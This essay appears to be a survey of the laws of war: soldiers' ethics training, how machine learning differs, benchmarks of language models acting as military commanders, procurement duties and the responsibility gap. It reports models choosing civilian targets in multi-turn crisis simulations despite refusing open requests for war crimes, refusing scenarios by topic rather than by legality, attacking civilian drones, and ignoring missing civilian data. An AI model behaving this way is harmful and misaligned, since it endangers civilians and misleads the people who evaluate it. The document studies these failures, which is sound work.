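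Legal instruction is most useful where moral intuition can mislead. Under the laws of war, civilians are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and cooking for insurgents does not count. But a soldier may think a villager who cooks for them has chosen a side, and may start to sort civilians into the guilty and the innocent. The law also does not excuse combatants who break the rules because the enemy did, though many of them think this is fair. Other rules, such as the meaning of the red cross emblem, are conventions that soldiers could not work out from moral intuition alone.

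The two ICRC studies disagree about how to teach the laws of war. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard recommended presenting the rules as law rather than morality, because soldiers can more easily persuade themselves that a killing was justified than that it was legal. Terry and McQuinn found that Australian and Philippine soldiers often cited their army's values as an influence on their conduct, and concluded that instructors should teach both the law and the values behind it. Terry and McQuinn's advice seems better for small units far from any superior, where soldiers who obey only from fear of punishment have little reason to obey.

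### Knowing the rules and obeying them

For the 2004 study, researchers also questioned about a hundred combatants and former combatants in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard found that respondents were much readier to acknowledge the rules than to apply them. They attribute the gap to pressure from comrades, obedience to superiors, and "moral disengagement", in which a fighter finds justifications for a crime or comes to see the enemy as less than human. Violations seemed to result less often from criminal orders than from the lack of a clear order to obey the law, or from a hint that nobody would mind. However, the questionnaire measured what people said they would do, so it cannot show how large the gap is in battle.

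An exercise at Australia's Royal Military College tested behaviour more directly. Instructors kept cadets short of food and sleep for a week, then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many took part. Terry and McQuinn report that the cadets were shocked when they later heard anonymised recordings of themselves, and that the cadets said this had taught them more than any other part of their training. The college has since added training under stress to its ethics programme.

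The best-known figures on wartime conduct come from the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV), which surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating non-combatants, meaning they had damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked someone when it was not necessary, according to an army news release by Harben (2007), *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. The proportion was nearly twice as high among troops with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem. The advocacy group Human Rights First pointed out that only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

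These figures are rough. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) break down the same survey in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, published in the Lancet, and report that 13 per cent of the soldiers had damaged property unnecessarily. That fits a combined figure of 10 per cent for soldiers and Marines only if hardly any Marines had mistreated anyone. The survey also counted people rather than incidents, so a soldier who kicked one man in nine months counted the same as one who did it every week. The published questions on the soldiers' own conduct cover insults, damage and blows, but not unlawful killings or honest mistakes. Soldiers may also have concealed misconduct, although the survey was anonymous.

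### Whether more training changes conduct

A second survey in 2007 found almost the same rates, and the general commanding one of the US divisions in Iraq ordered a new training programme. A team led by the division's psychiatrist, and including a lawyer and a chaplain, designed a session of 60 to 90 minutes that used film clips to start discussions. In one clip, from *Platoon*, soldiers search a village just after a fight. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until everyone had taken part.

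Warner and colleagues assessed the programme in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. They compared the answers 397 soldiers gave in the 2007 survey with those of 421 soldiers randomly selected from the same brigade three to four months after the training.

| Soldiers who reported that they | Across Iraq, 2006 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 37% | 30% | 21% |
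| damaged property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 5% |
| hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 36% | 59% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 42% | 64% |

The share of soldiers who had faced an ethical situation they did not know how to respond to fell from 30 to 11 per cent. The results are weakest on physical violence, where the number who admitted hitting or kicking someone fell from 24 to 14, a difference that could be due to chance. The share who said that members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force, barely changed.

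The study had no comparison group without the training, and because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers could not follow individual soldiers. Warner and colleagues argue that conduct would have worsened without the training, since soldiers elsewhere in Iraq reported more misconduct the longer they had been there. But the brigade's last months may have been quieter. The questions about combat apparently covered the whole deployment, yet 51 per cent of the later group had come under attack or ambush, compared with 50 per cent of the earlier group, who had spent only about a third as long in Iraq. Combat exposure was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the study, so a lull could explain part of the improvement, though it would less easily explain why many more soldiers were willing to report a comrade.

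Longer training seems to have a larger effect on attitudes. Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, surveyed 1,126 US Army officer trainees at the beginning or end of their courses. Some were at the West Point military academy, where the four-year course includes many hours on the laws of war and ethics. The others were in a part-time university programme or a three-month officer course. Bell asked whether they would put their own unit at risk to limit civilian deaths. At the start, trainees in all three programmes were undecided or put their unit first. Views were the same or only slightly different at the end of the two shorter programmes, while West Point cadets at the end of their course put civilians first. Civilian students showed no such change over their years at university.

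The shorter courses did make trainees more willing to protect civilians even if that compromised a military objective. Soldiers may find it easier to give up a target than to accept a greater risk to their friends. The ICRC's *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law*, the full report on this research, identifies concern for the unit's safety and for military advantage as two influences that work against restraint.

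To find out whether the attitudes lasted into combat, Bell asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led them. Veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced the laws of war more than other officers but were no stricter about other rules, so general strictness does not explain the difference. They also rated West Point graduates higher on promoting ethical values and protecting civilians, though these differences were not statistically significant. Bell attributes the result only partly to West Point's longer legal training, since West Point differs from the other programmes in many other ways, including whom it admits.

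Veterans whose leaders had stressed protecting civilians as a matter of principle were much more likely to say their unit had made it a priority. This held after Bell allowed for enemy threat, time under fire and unit discipline, and it is what Corn's account would predict. However, the same veterans rated both the leader and the unit, so a veteran who admired his lieutenant might have rated both highly.

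### The influence of the unit

Comrades can strengthen the effect of legal training or undo it. For the 2018 study, Bell surveyed 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. In one experiment, Australian soldiers had to advise a commander on whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area, where an attack would probably kill civilians. Some learned that the unit's legal officer considered the attack unlawful, some learned that most of their comrades thought it unethical, and some learned both. Officers' support for the attack fell most when they learned both. Ordinary soldiers responded less to either kind of information. In a related experiment, comrades' objections already had much of their effect when half the group shared them, which led Terry and McQuinn to suggest that training need not convince everyone.

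The same loyalty can protect offenders. Terry and McQuinn noted that bonds between comrades are especially close in special forces, which work in small groups away from other units. Two years later, an official inquiry found credible evidence that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed prisoners and civilians in Afghanistan. Australia's armed forces broadly accept the laws of war, but a unit's subculture can override the official rules, according to Good Authority's *Australia discovered that its special forces committed war crimes in Afghanistan*.

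### Why the law adds punishment

Training therefore gives a benchmark of fewer violations, not zero. Even after the course in Iraq, about one soldier in twenty reported destroying property needlessly within the previous three months, and one in thirty reported hitting or kicking a non-combatant. These figures are shares of soldiers, not of attacks, which matters when comparing a machine with these soldiers.

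Punishment is meant to deal with the violations that remain. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard call for penalties even for offences less serious than war crimes, because small abuses that go unpunished make larger ones seem acceptable. In the Australian and Philippine surveys, soldiers took the threat of punishment under national law much more seriously than under international law. Their comrades' expectations and their army's values influenced them more than either threat.

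Armies have often failed to carry out the threat of punishment. In *Taming America's Warriors* (2025), Hamm, a retired Marine, describes progress in reducing American troops' violence against non-combatants, but also failures to hold perpetrators to account. Many cases depend on a comrade's willingness to report them, and even after the training in Iraq, more than a third of soldiers did not say that they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent person.

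## Whether a weapon system can be trained as a soldier is

Training a machine-learning system has little in common with training a recruit. Engineers train a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or billions of them. An image recogniser, for example, takes the pixels of a picture and returns the probability that it shows a tank. Before training, the parameters are random, so the answers are worthless.

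To train the recogniser, engineers collect pictures that people have labelled "tank" or "not a tank". The model produces an answer for each picture, and a formula called the loss function turns the difference between the answer and the label into a penalty. Software then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this until the average penalty stops falling. Other systems learn from rewards. The model acts, usually in a simulator, and software automatically scores the result and makes high-scoring actions more likely next time. Language models, the software behind chatbots, first go through a long stage of learning to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, and then usually go through both kinds of training.

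A recruit can apply the rule about surrender to a man waving a white shirt, but an image recogniser isn't given a rule. Engineers have to train it on pictures of people surrendering in many ways, and it may still fail on a way they left out. It may also come to depend on an accidental feature of the pictures, as Soviet anti-tank dogs came to depend on the smell of diesel. Language models are a partial exception because users can give them rules in plain words, but the output may not follow those rules.

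Engineers, unlike drill sergeants, also have to put a number on how much worse it is to attack a civilian than to let a fighter go. Suppose they choose nineteen times worse. If p is the probability that the person in view is a fighter, attacking has an expected loss of 19 × (1 − p) and holding fire has an expected loss of p. The two are equal at p = 0.95, so the system should attack only above that threshold. If the ratio is four to one, the threshold drops to 0.8. The laws of war require an attacker to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian, but they specify neither a ratio nor how much doubt is enough.

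### The training objection

The argument behind Crootof's doubt that training can work on a machine goes roughly as follows:

1. Instruction in the laws of war works only on someone who already has common sense, flexibility and a basic morality.
2. Machines have none of these.
3. So nobody can instruct a machine in the laws of war, and a state that fields one in a soldier's place cannot meet its duty to train.

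The claim about instruction holds for recruits, but a commander can often lawfully use a weapon that has none of these qualities. For example, a munition that homes in on radar signals does not need to be able to recognise a surrender, as long as its user sends it only where the radars are military.

Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, summarise the roboticist Noel Sharkey's blunt case against machines. He argued that a robot's sensors might let it identify something as a human being, but not much else. The law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code, and common-sense reasoning about a battlefield may require more computation than any machine could manage.

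Even if Sharkey were right, the conclusion would not follow in law. The duty to instruct concerns the people in a state's armed forces. A state does not breach the Geneva Conventions by failing to instruct a missile, or an autonomous weapon system, as long as the system counts as a weapon. The objection therefore works well against enrolling the machine as a combatant, but much less well against using it. A practical problem remains, because soldiers use common sense to fill the gaps in short rules. If a machine has none, its designers or its commander must fill those gaps in advance.

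### Early attempts to build the law into software

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to fill the gaps with explicit rules. In the late 2000s, with US Army funding, he designed an "ethical governor", software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. He named it after the governor on a steam engine, which closes the valve when the engine runs too fast.

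The weapon stays locked by default. The governor holds a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and a list of obligations from the mission's orders. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor checks the proposal against every prohibition and blocks it if any applies. Otherwise, it checks that the orders call for an attack on this target. It then estimates the damage to nearby people and buildings for each available weapon and firing position, and looks for the least harmful combination that would still be effective. If that combination would do too much harm relative to the target's military value, the weapon stays locked. In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the location.

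This logic is easy to inspect, but the hardest part is identifying the figures as fighters and the field as a cemetery, which must happen first. If the sensors label a wedding party as a platoon, the proposal passes every check. The governor remained a research prototype, and Arkin's group later adapted the idea for a robot meant to mediate between patients with Parkinson's disease and their carers. In 2013 Arkin, though still optimistic about the technology, supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they could meet international standards.

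The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried the opposite method, learning from cases. In 2006 he described a small neural network that he had trained on short descriptions of killing or allowing someone to die, each labelled morally acceptable or unacceptable. The network contained no moral rules, yet it could classify cases outside its training data. Guarini thought that revising a verdict in the light of other cases was much harder and might require explicit principles.

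No army has announced a weapon that uses either design, but both ideas persist. In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, West (2024), a Canadian law professor and former armoured officer, recommends hard limits much like Arkin's prohibitions. West suggests programming a system never to select children, hospitals or ambulances, even where the law would allow an attack. Learning from cases has advanced further, since language models learn from more examples of moral and legal argument than Guarini could have entered by hand.

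### How current models handle the rules on attack

Language models have weakened Sharkey's point about common sense. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model had to draft a plan as the commander of one side, in situations with human shields, heritage sites or military targets next to protected buildings. Military lawyers turned the law into checklists, which three language models used to mark the plans.

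The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92 per cent of the decisions where a legal constraint applied. Two other large commercial models scored 88.5 and 85 per cent, and three large open models, which anyone can download, scored between 76 and 82 per cent. Three small models running on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 per cent. The large commercial models mostly made subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several competing aims. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

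The three models used as judges were also among the nine under test, and they agreed with human experts 85 to 93 per cent of the time on a sample of 27 scenarios. Differences of a few points between the best models therefore mean little, but marking errors are unlikely to explain the gap between large and small models. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and stronger models have come out since. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested twenty-one models on US military doctrine, also found wide variation and systematic failures.

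Small models matter because a drone can use only its onboard software when the enemy jams its radio link. Engineers often shrink these models further by storing each parameter less precisely. When Li and colleagues reduced the small models from 16 bits per parameter to 4, legal compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent, a steeper drop than in tactical quality. The models were still too slow, meeting a five-second limit in fewer than 15 per cent of the scenarios. It would be reckless to give a weapon to any of these three models, and a commander would learn little about them from the scores of larger related models.

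Legal knowledge is also of little use if the software misidentifies what is in front of it. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes a simulated defence against drones in which three models that can interpret images chose what to attack. Each approaching object had a 70 per cent chance of being a hostile drone, 15 per cent of being a bird and 15 per cent of being a harmless civilian drone. In 240 games the models attacked at most one bird, but each attacked dozens of civilian drones, in some cases over a hundred. Distinction in a guerrilla war is more like telling the two kinds of drone apart than recognising a bird, because fighters and farmers may wear the same clothes.

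There is less evidence of flexibility. A careful officer who knows less takes fewer risks or asks for more information. Li and colleagues deleted part of each scenario and scored the plans again. The best model's tactical score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 per cent of the information was missing, and to 0.52 at 60 per cent. Contradictory reports lowered the score further, to 0.48 when they affected 40 per cent of the information. The models seldom responded with caution. When details about terrain and nearby civilians were missing, they often just compared troop numbers. The scores measure tactics, not legality, so they do not prove that violations increased. But a plan that ignores civilians because a report omitted them would hardly satisfy the rule on precautions.

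Results on basic morality depend heavily on how researchers test for it. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested eight models with 322 requests that openly called for violations of the ICRC's 161 customary rules. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused over 90 per cent of the requests and that the best, including GPT-4o, refused over 98 per cent, but it calls these refusals fragile. Mavi and colleagues also found that requests in technical language, or for computer code, exposed weaknesses.

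Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested GPT-4o differently, along with Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models acted as states in a simulated crisis and chose their own actions over several turns. In 90 simulations, all three models selected some civilian targets. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47. The average score for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. All three models are now old. Still, a high refusal rate is poor evidence of lawful conduct, because GPT-4o refused nearly every open request for a war crime but chose civilian targets in this longer task.

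Refusals can also follow the subject of a request more closely than its legality. In WARBENCH, the three commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused one from the former Soviet region, where the violence was just as bad. A soldier with a basic morality would not treat the two sets of scenarios differently.

Having a model reason in writing before it answers is a simple measure that seems to help. It raised legal compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points in the five WARBENCH models that can do it. The written steps often included a check that the target was not a protected site. Li and colleagues suggest instructing models to list three legal constraints before they recommend anything, which resembles the lieutenant's reminder before a patrol, but they did not test this instruction.

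So the claim that machines lack all three qualities is too crude. Large models can apply a good deal of law, and the everyday knowledge behind it, to new cases. They are much worse at becoming cautious when they lack information. It is still unknown whether they make the same decisions better or worse than soldiers do, because the surveys of soldiers counted people who admitted misconduct, while these tests count decisions.

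### One recogniser in two places

Even a system with an excellent test score may be lawful to use in one place and not in another. In an invented example, a recogniser flags 95 per cent of the fighters it sees and 5 per cent of the civilians. An army uses it first on a stretch of front line that most civilians have left, and then in a town where a few fighters are hiding.

| | Fighters present | Civilians present | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
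|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 1,800 | 200 | 1,710 | 10 | 1 in 172 |
| Town | 100 | 1,900 | 95 | 95 | 1 in 2 |

The software is identical in both places. At the front, a person it flags has a 99.4 per cent chance of being a fighter, which is above the 95 per cent threshold that follows from counting a wrongful attack on a civilian as nineteen times as bad as sparing a fighter. In the town the chance is 50 per cent, so attacking everyone the system flags would kill as many civilians as fighters. To make a flag as reliable in the town as at the front, engineers would have to cut the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 3,400.

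A commander could plausibly defend using the system at the front, although ten civilians would still be in danger and the duty to take precautions would still apply. The commander would need a further check to defend using it in the town, because half of the system's flags there would be wrong, leaving a flagged person's status in doubt.

A soldier who moved from the front to the town would soon notice that most people there were civilians, and under a decent officer he would become slower to shoot. Engineers can imitate this by giving the software an estimate of how many fighters are in the area, but someone has to make that estimate, and it may be out of date within hours. The error rates may also change, because engineers measured the 5 per cent on test pictures, and a town full of men carrying tools could produce far more false alarms. This supports Crootof's view that a weapon review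 should approve such a system only for conditions like those of its tests.

### Whether only performance matters

Trabucco and Heller think the whole dispute should be settled by measurements of this kind. They see nothing ethical in preferring soldiers to a machine that complies with the law more often, since that would mean accepting more deaths so that humans could do the killing. For each rule, they want researchers to list the mental tasks that compliance requires, find out how well machines and soldiers perform each task and how much both could improve, and then identify the situations in which each does better.

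They illustrate this with a group of women cutting grass with sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. To avoid a mistake, an attacker must recognize that the women wear neither uniforms nor military badges, that they are cutting grass and not digging trenches, and that the metal objects are sickles and not rifles. None of these tasks requires a conscience. American soldiers in Afghanistan failed at them when they faced this situation. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns and took the absence of headscarves as a sign that the farmers were men, although the women were using the scarves to carry grass. They killed one person and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old.

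Trabucco and Heller make the familiar points about fatigue and fear, and also argue that a machine would not assume people were hostile merely because it expected to find the enemy there. This is too generous, because a recogniser that uses an estimate of how many fighters are in the area has that expectation built in. If the estimate is too high, the recogniser will flag farmers as fighters.

If machines turn out to be better than people at some task, the rule on precautions may require their use. West accepts this and adds that a commander may not rely on a system that makes these assessments less well than the people available.

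The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock argues that machine-learning software is unfit to advise on whether an attack is proportionate, because it reaches its results in a way too unlike the legal reasoning that the proportionality rule requires. A commander who accepts six civilian deaths to destroy a bridge can explain that it was the last crossing open to an enemy division, and a lawyer can challenge that explanation. If the software gives only a score of 0.83, the lawyer has no reasoning to challenge. Language models can write out reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

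Woodcock's argument is much stronger for proportionality than for distinction. Somebody can check afterwards whether a vehicle was a tank, and it would be odd to ask more of a recogniser than a correct answer, but no one can check in the same way whether six deaths were excessive. The WARBENCH checklists reflect the views of the military lawyers who wrote them, so a high score for proportionality measures agreement with those lawyers. That is useful to a commander who wants to know what competent lawyers would probably say, but the commander must still decide whether they would be right about this particular bridge.

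Many attacks don't raise the issue because no civilians are nearby. For other attacks, West suggests that engineers could set a system to hold fire once its estimate of civilian harm passes a limit. A person would still make the judgement, but earlier, when choosing the limit.

### Procurement officials, commanders and operators

Corn concludes that, because the field commander lacks influence over a machine, the decisive preparation takes place before the weapon enters service. In his scheme, the armed force first states the system's task and purpose, as it would for an infantry unit, and any limits on its use. The task might be to find and suppress air defences. The government sets a national standard of legal compliance that every system must meet before it enters service. Lawyers who know the laws of war and have had time to understand the software then carry out the weapon review.

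Corn wants the standard to be higher than the one for soldiers, partly because the commander cannot correct the machine later. He also thinks experts can examine software for defects, whereas a recruit's defects may stay hidden until it is too late. His example is Robert Bales, the US Army sergeant who massacred villagers in Kandahar in 2012. This second reason is less convincing now, because engineers can find and repair a faulty line of ordinary code, but a trained network has no line that defines a fighter. Mostly they can only test it, retrain it and test it again.

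Corn would also make the officials who approve a weapon criminally responsible for its foreseeable failures. Command responsibility already covers some crimes that a commander should have known his subordinates would commit, and Corn proposes an equivalent for procurement. If a weapon's attack breaches the laws of war, and the process of approving the weapon was objectively inadequate to ensure compliance, the official who approved it would be criminally responsible for the violation. Corn concedes that states would have to change the law, because procurement officials rarely command anyone and current doctrine therefore cannot support his proposal.

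The proposal usefully gives a named person a reason to refuse a bad system. In the invented example, it would apply to an official who approved the recogniser for use in towns without having anyone test it in one, but not to a commander who took a system approved for the front line into the town. Corn wants to shift the focus from the field commander to the procurement official, but the example suggests that the law needs to cover both.

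Officials may in turn depend on the manufacturer, and those who have seen only its test results are not in a good position to certify a weapon system. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over reliance*, agree that designers should take the laws of war into account from the start, but warn that states may over-rely on industry to make military AI "lawful by design".

West gives field commanders a larger role than Corn does. She argues that they need "predictability, training and discipline" before they can rely on an autonomous weapon system or a decision-support system (software that proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve).

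She accepts that a system based on machine learning will never be entirely predictable, but thinks that testing, built-in constraints and limits on use can make it predictable enough. She borrows the idea of "dynamic diligence" from the law professor Peter Margulies, in which the unit using a system monitors it during operation, adapts it to changing conditions and reviews its performance afterwards. The unit can override the system or shut it down at any time, and limits how long, how widely and on what scale it operates. This would give a field unit some of the continuing influence that Corn thought impossible, but only if the unit has the technicians and communications to exercise it.

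In West's account, both people and machines need training. Soldiers learn how the weapon works, practise with it in a small unit under stress, and then use it in larger exercises that imitate battle. They also learn to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over other evidence. The system needs training on data and in conditions like those it will meet. By that standard, a recogniser trained only at the front has not been trained for use in the town, however well it scored.

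Discipline, as West uses the term, has no counterpart in the machine. It means that soldiers would accept danger to themselves rather than use the system unlawfully, and would refuse an unlawful order to use it. Units need procedures to report, investigate and punish misuse, including misuse in exercises. Engineers can retrain a system that fails an exercise, but the prospect of retraining does not deter the system.

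West also lists what a commander has to know before relying on such a system, including how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area, how well the system can tell lawful targets from protected ones, how recent its data are, and how strongly its settings favour holding fire. A test score gives only partial information about how well the system can tell targets apart, and no information about how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area.

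American policy already puts duties of this kind on people. The Department of Defense's 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapon's design and the training of its users must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive sets no fixed level, and the United States has told other governments that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

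The wording may not last, since the presidential memorandum's deadline for an update passed by the end of September 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for a limited update to the definitions. A new boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons would affect the duty of care less than other parts of the policy, because that duty covers both.

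The United States also put the phrase "appropriate care" into the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it drew up in 2023. Endorsing states agree that their personnel should exercise such care when developing, deploying or using military AI, and that defence staff should be able to audit how engineers built it. They also agree to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' capabilities and limitations and be less prone to automation bias. Thirty-two states endorsed the declaration at first, and 54 had done so by September 2024, when Canada and Portugal were leading a working group on its accountability provisions. The declaration is not legally binding.

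"Appropriate care" is not an established term in the laws of war. West takes it to mean a conscious decision about a particular use, informed by how the system works, the operator's training, the target, the surroundings and the law. Neither the directive's general duty of care nor the declaration sets a maximum error rate, just as the Geneva Conventions set no test for soldiers. An army could count its operators as trained after teaching them that the recogniser finds 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of civilians. They might still switch it on in the town unless the army also taught them to ask how many civilians were in the area.

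## The moral argument that nobody is responsible

An operator who switches on a recogniser in a crowded town, knowing how often it mistakes civilians for fighters, is plainly to blame for the result. Some philosophers argue that more advanced weapons will wrongfully kill people with nobody to blame, so armies should not use them. Their argument is about moral responsibility, so a court's verdict would not settle it.

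A useful test case is the hypothetical anti-tank system that reviewers approved in March. It learned to treat columns moving at night as armoured, and in June it attacked an aid convoy.

### Matthias on learning machines and Sparrow on war

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is about learning machines in general. Matthias starts from the usual division of responsibility between makers and users. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down her house, the fault is hers, but if the candle explodes, the fault is the manufacturer's. The user learns from instructions, written or not, what a product will do, and control of it thereby passes to her.

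A machine that learns in use upsets this arrangement, because no manual can specify what it will do next. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift has no defect. It learns by trial and error, and such a system has to make some errors in order to improve. His argument can be set out like this:

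1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it.
2. Some machines change the rules they act on while in use, so neither the maker nor the user has enough control over everything they do.
3. So it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of the things these machines do.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and wanted morality and law to find a way of dealing with the gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a stricter conclusion about war. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues as follows:

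1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because the weapon makes choices that they neither controlled nor predicted.
3. The commander cannot, because her orders influence the weapon's choices but do not determine them.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. So no army may use such a weapon.

Matthias holds that a machine's unpredictability is enough to create a responsibility gap, but Sparrow disagrees. An artillery officer can't predict exactly where each shell will land, but he accepts that risk when he fires and remains responsible for the people he hits. Sparrow's argument applies only to a machine that chooses its targets for its own reasons, based on something like beliefs, desires and values that it revises with experience.

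Sparrow wrote in 2007 that the autonomous weapons then in existence were still comparable to other long-range weapons. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he conceded that his argument that nobody is responsible probably depends on a richer idea of autonomy than the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system. He thought at least some of the weapons then in development would have no agency and would simply carry out their users' intentions. Language models look more like the machine he imagined, if the reasons they write out really produce their choices.

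The anti-tank system fits Matthias's argument rather than Sparrow's, because it had no motive for attacking the convoy but had changed since anyone last examined it.

### Whether anyone can punish a machine

Sparrow considers whether an army could punish a machine by docking its wages, if it earned any, or by restraining, damaging or destroying it. He doubts that any of these would count as punishment, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and the suffering has to matter morally. For it to matter, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged the machine if it later turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a person in the moral sense, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in place of soldiers.

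The criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy takes the opposite view. He has argued that criminal law could apply to artificial intelligence systems and that familiar penalties have counterparts for software, such as deletion in place of execution.

Deletion would not deter other machines, however. When an army jails a sergeant for shooting prisoners, other sergeants who hear about it have a reason not to do the same. Deleting one copy of a targeting program gives the other copies no such reason. Engineers can retrain them all to make a similar attack less likely, but the retraining would work just as well if nobody had deleted the first copy.

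The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes a more careful case for punishment. It argues that a robot that works among people will have to learn from their criticism, much as people do. To do this, the robot would need an internal state that represents what it did wrong and how serious that was, and that changes how it evaluates similar actions in future. The essay calls this state "machine guilt" and argues that it need not be unpleasant. The robot could therefore respond to blame without being able to suffer, which would avoid Sparrow's conclusion that a punishable machine must be a moral person. The essay acknowledges that such robots are a long way off.

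Whether criticising a robot with machine guilt would be punishment depends on what punishment is for. If the aim is to correct the offender, the criticism might work, but so would ordinary retraining, and it is hard to see what calling it punishment adds. If the aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, a painless update falls short. Sparrow imagines a grieving relative who asks whether the machine has been punished enough. An engineer could truthfully tell her that it is now less likely to attack convoys, but this would not answer her question.

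Some states prosecute companies even though companies feel nothing, and some philosophers think that an organised group can be morally responsible in its own right. But a weapon can't be punished in the way a company can, because a fine affects a company through people. Its owners lose money, and its directors can understand the reproach and change the policy that led to the crime. A weapon has no such people inside it. If a court fined the weapon and its manufacturer had to pay, the court would in effect be punishing the manufacturer.

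Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives autonomous weapon systems and groups as plausible examples of "merely minimal agents", which can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible for what they do. If he is right about groups, the comparison with companies does not support punishing machines.

### The retribution gap

Even if no one deserves punishment, people may still want to punish someone. The philosopher John Danaher called this problem the retribution gap in 2016. As The Gradient summarises his argument, people have an innate desire to see wrongdoers get what they deserve, but robots will not seem to deserve punishment. If robots cause a lot of harm, this desire will often go unsatisfied. The public may then look for scapegoats, such as programmers who did nothing wrong, or may lose faith in the idea that punishment should go to those who deserve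 it.

The Gradient doubts that the desire would go unsatisfied, because people readily treat robots as agents. It cites a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Players had to find seven items in a short time, which was easy enough for everyone to do, but Robovie insisted that each player had found only five. Experimenters secretly controlled the robot, though 71 per cent of the players believed it was operating on its own. Sixty-five per cent held Robovie accountable to some degree. Nobody held a vending machine accountable, while most thought a human would be fully accountable.

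This result is weak evidence about war. A player who loses his temper with a robot over a miscounted score has suffered no real harm. The players also met the robot face to face, whereas the survivors of an air strike may never see the machine and may be much more interested in who sent it. Still, the result suggests that people blame a robot less than a person but more than a simple device, so the retribution gap may be smaller than Danaher feared.

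A smaller retribution gap would not necessarily be better. The Gradient suggests that designers could build robots that satisfy the public's desire for retribution, but a public satisfied with the destruction of a drone might ask fewer questions about the officers who launched it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, fears that commanders will use such systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment, and regards this as a more pressing danger than machines acquiring moral standing.

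### Whether controlling the risk is enough

Himmelreich argues that commanders are responsible because they do have the relevant kind of control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she could give an order such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.

A commander who orders a reliable system to bomb a particular compound at a particular time controls whether the compound is bombed. If she instead orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, she doesn't control whether it hits any particular vehicle, because in a slightly different situation it might have picked another one. But she does control whether the system is deployed, and so whether people in the region are at risk of attack. Himmelreich holds her responsible for imposing that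 risk.

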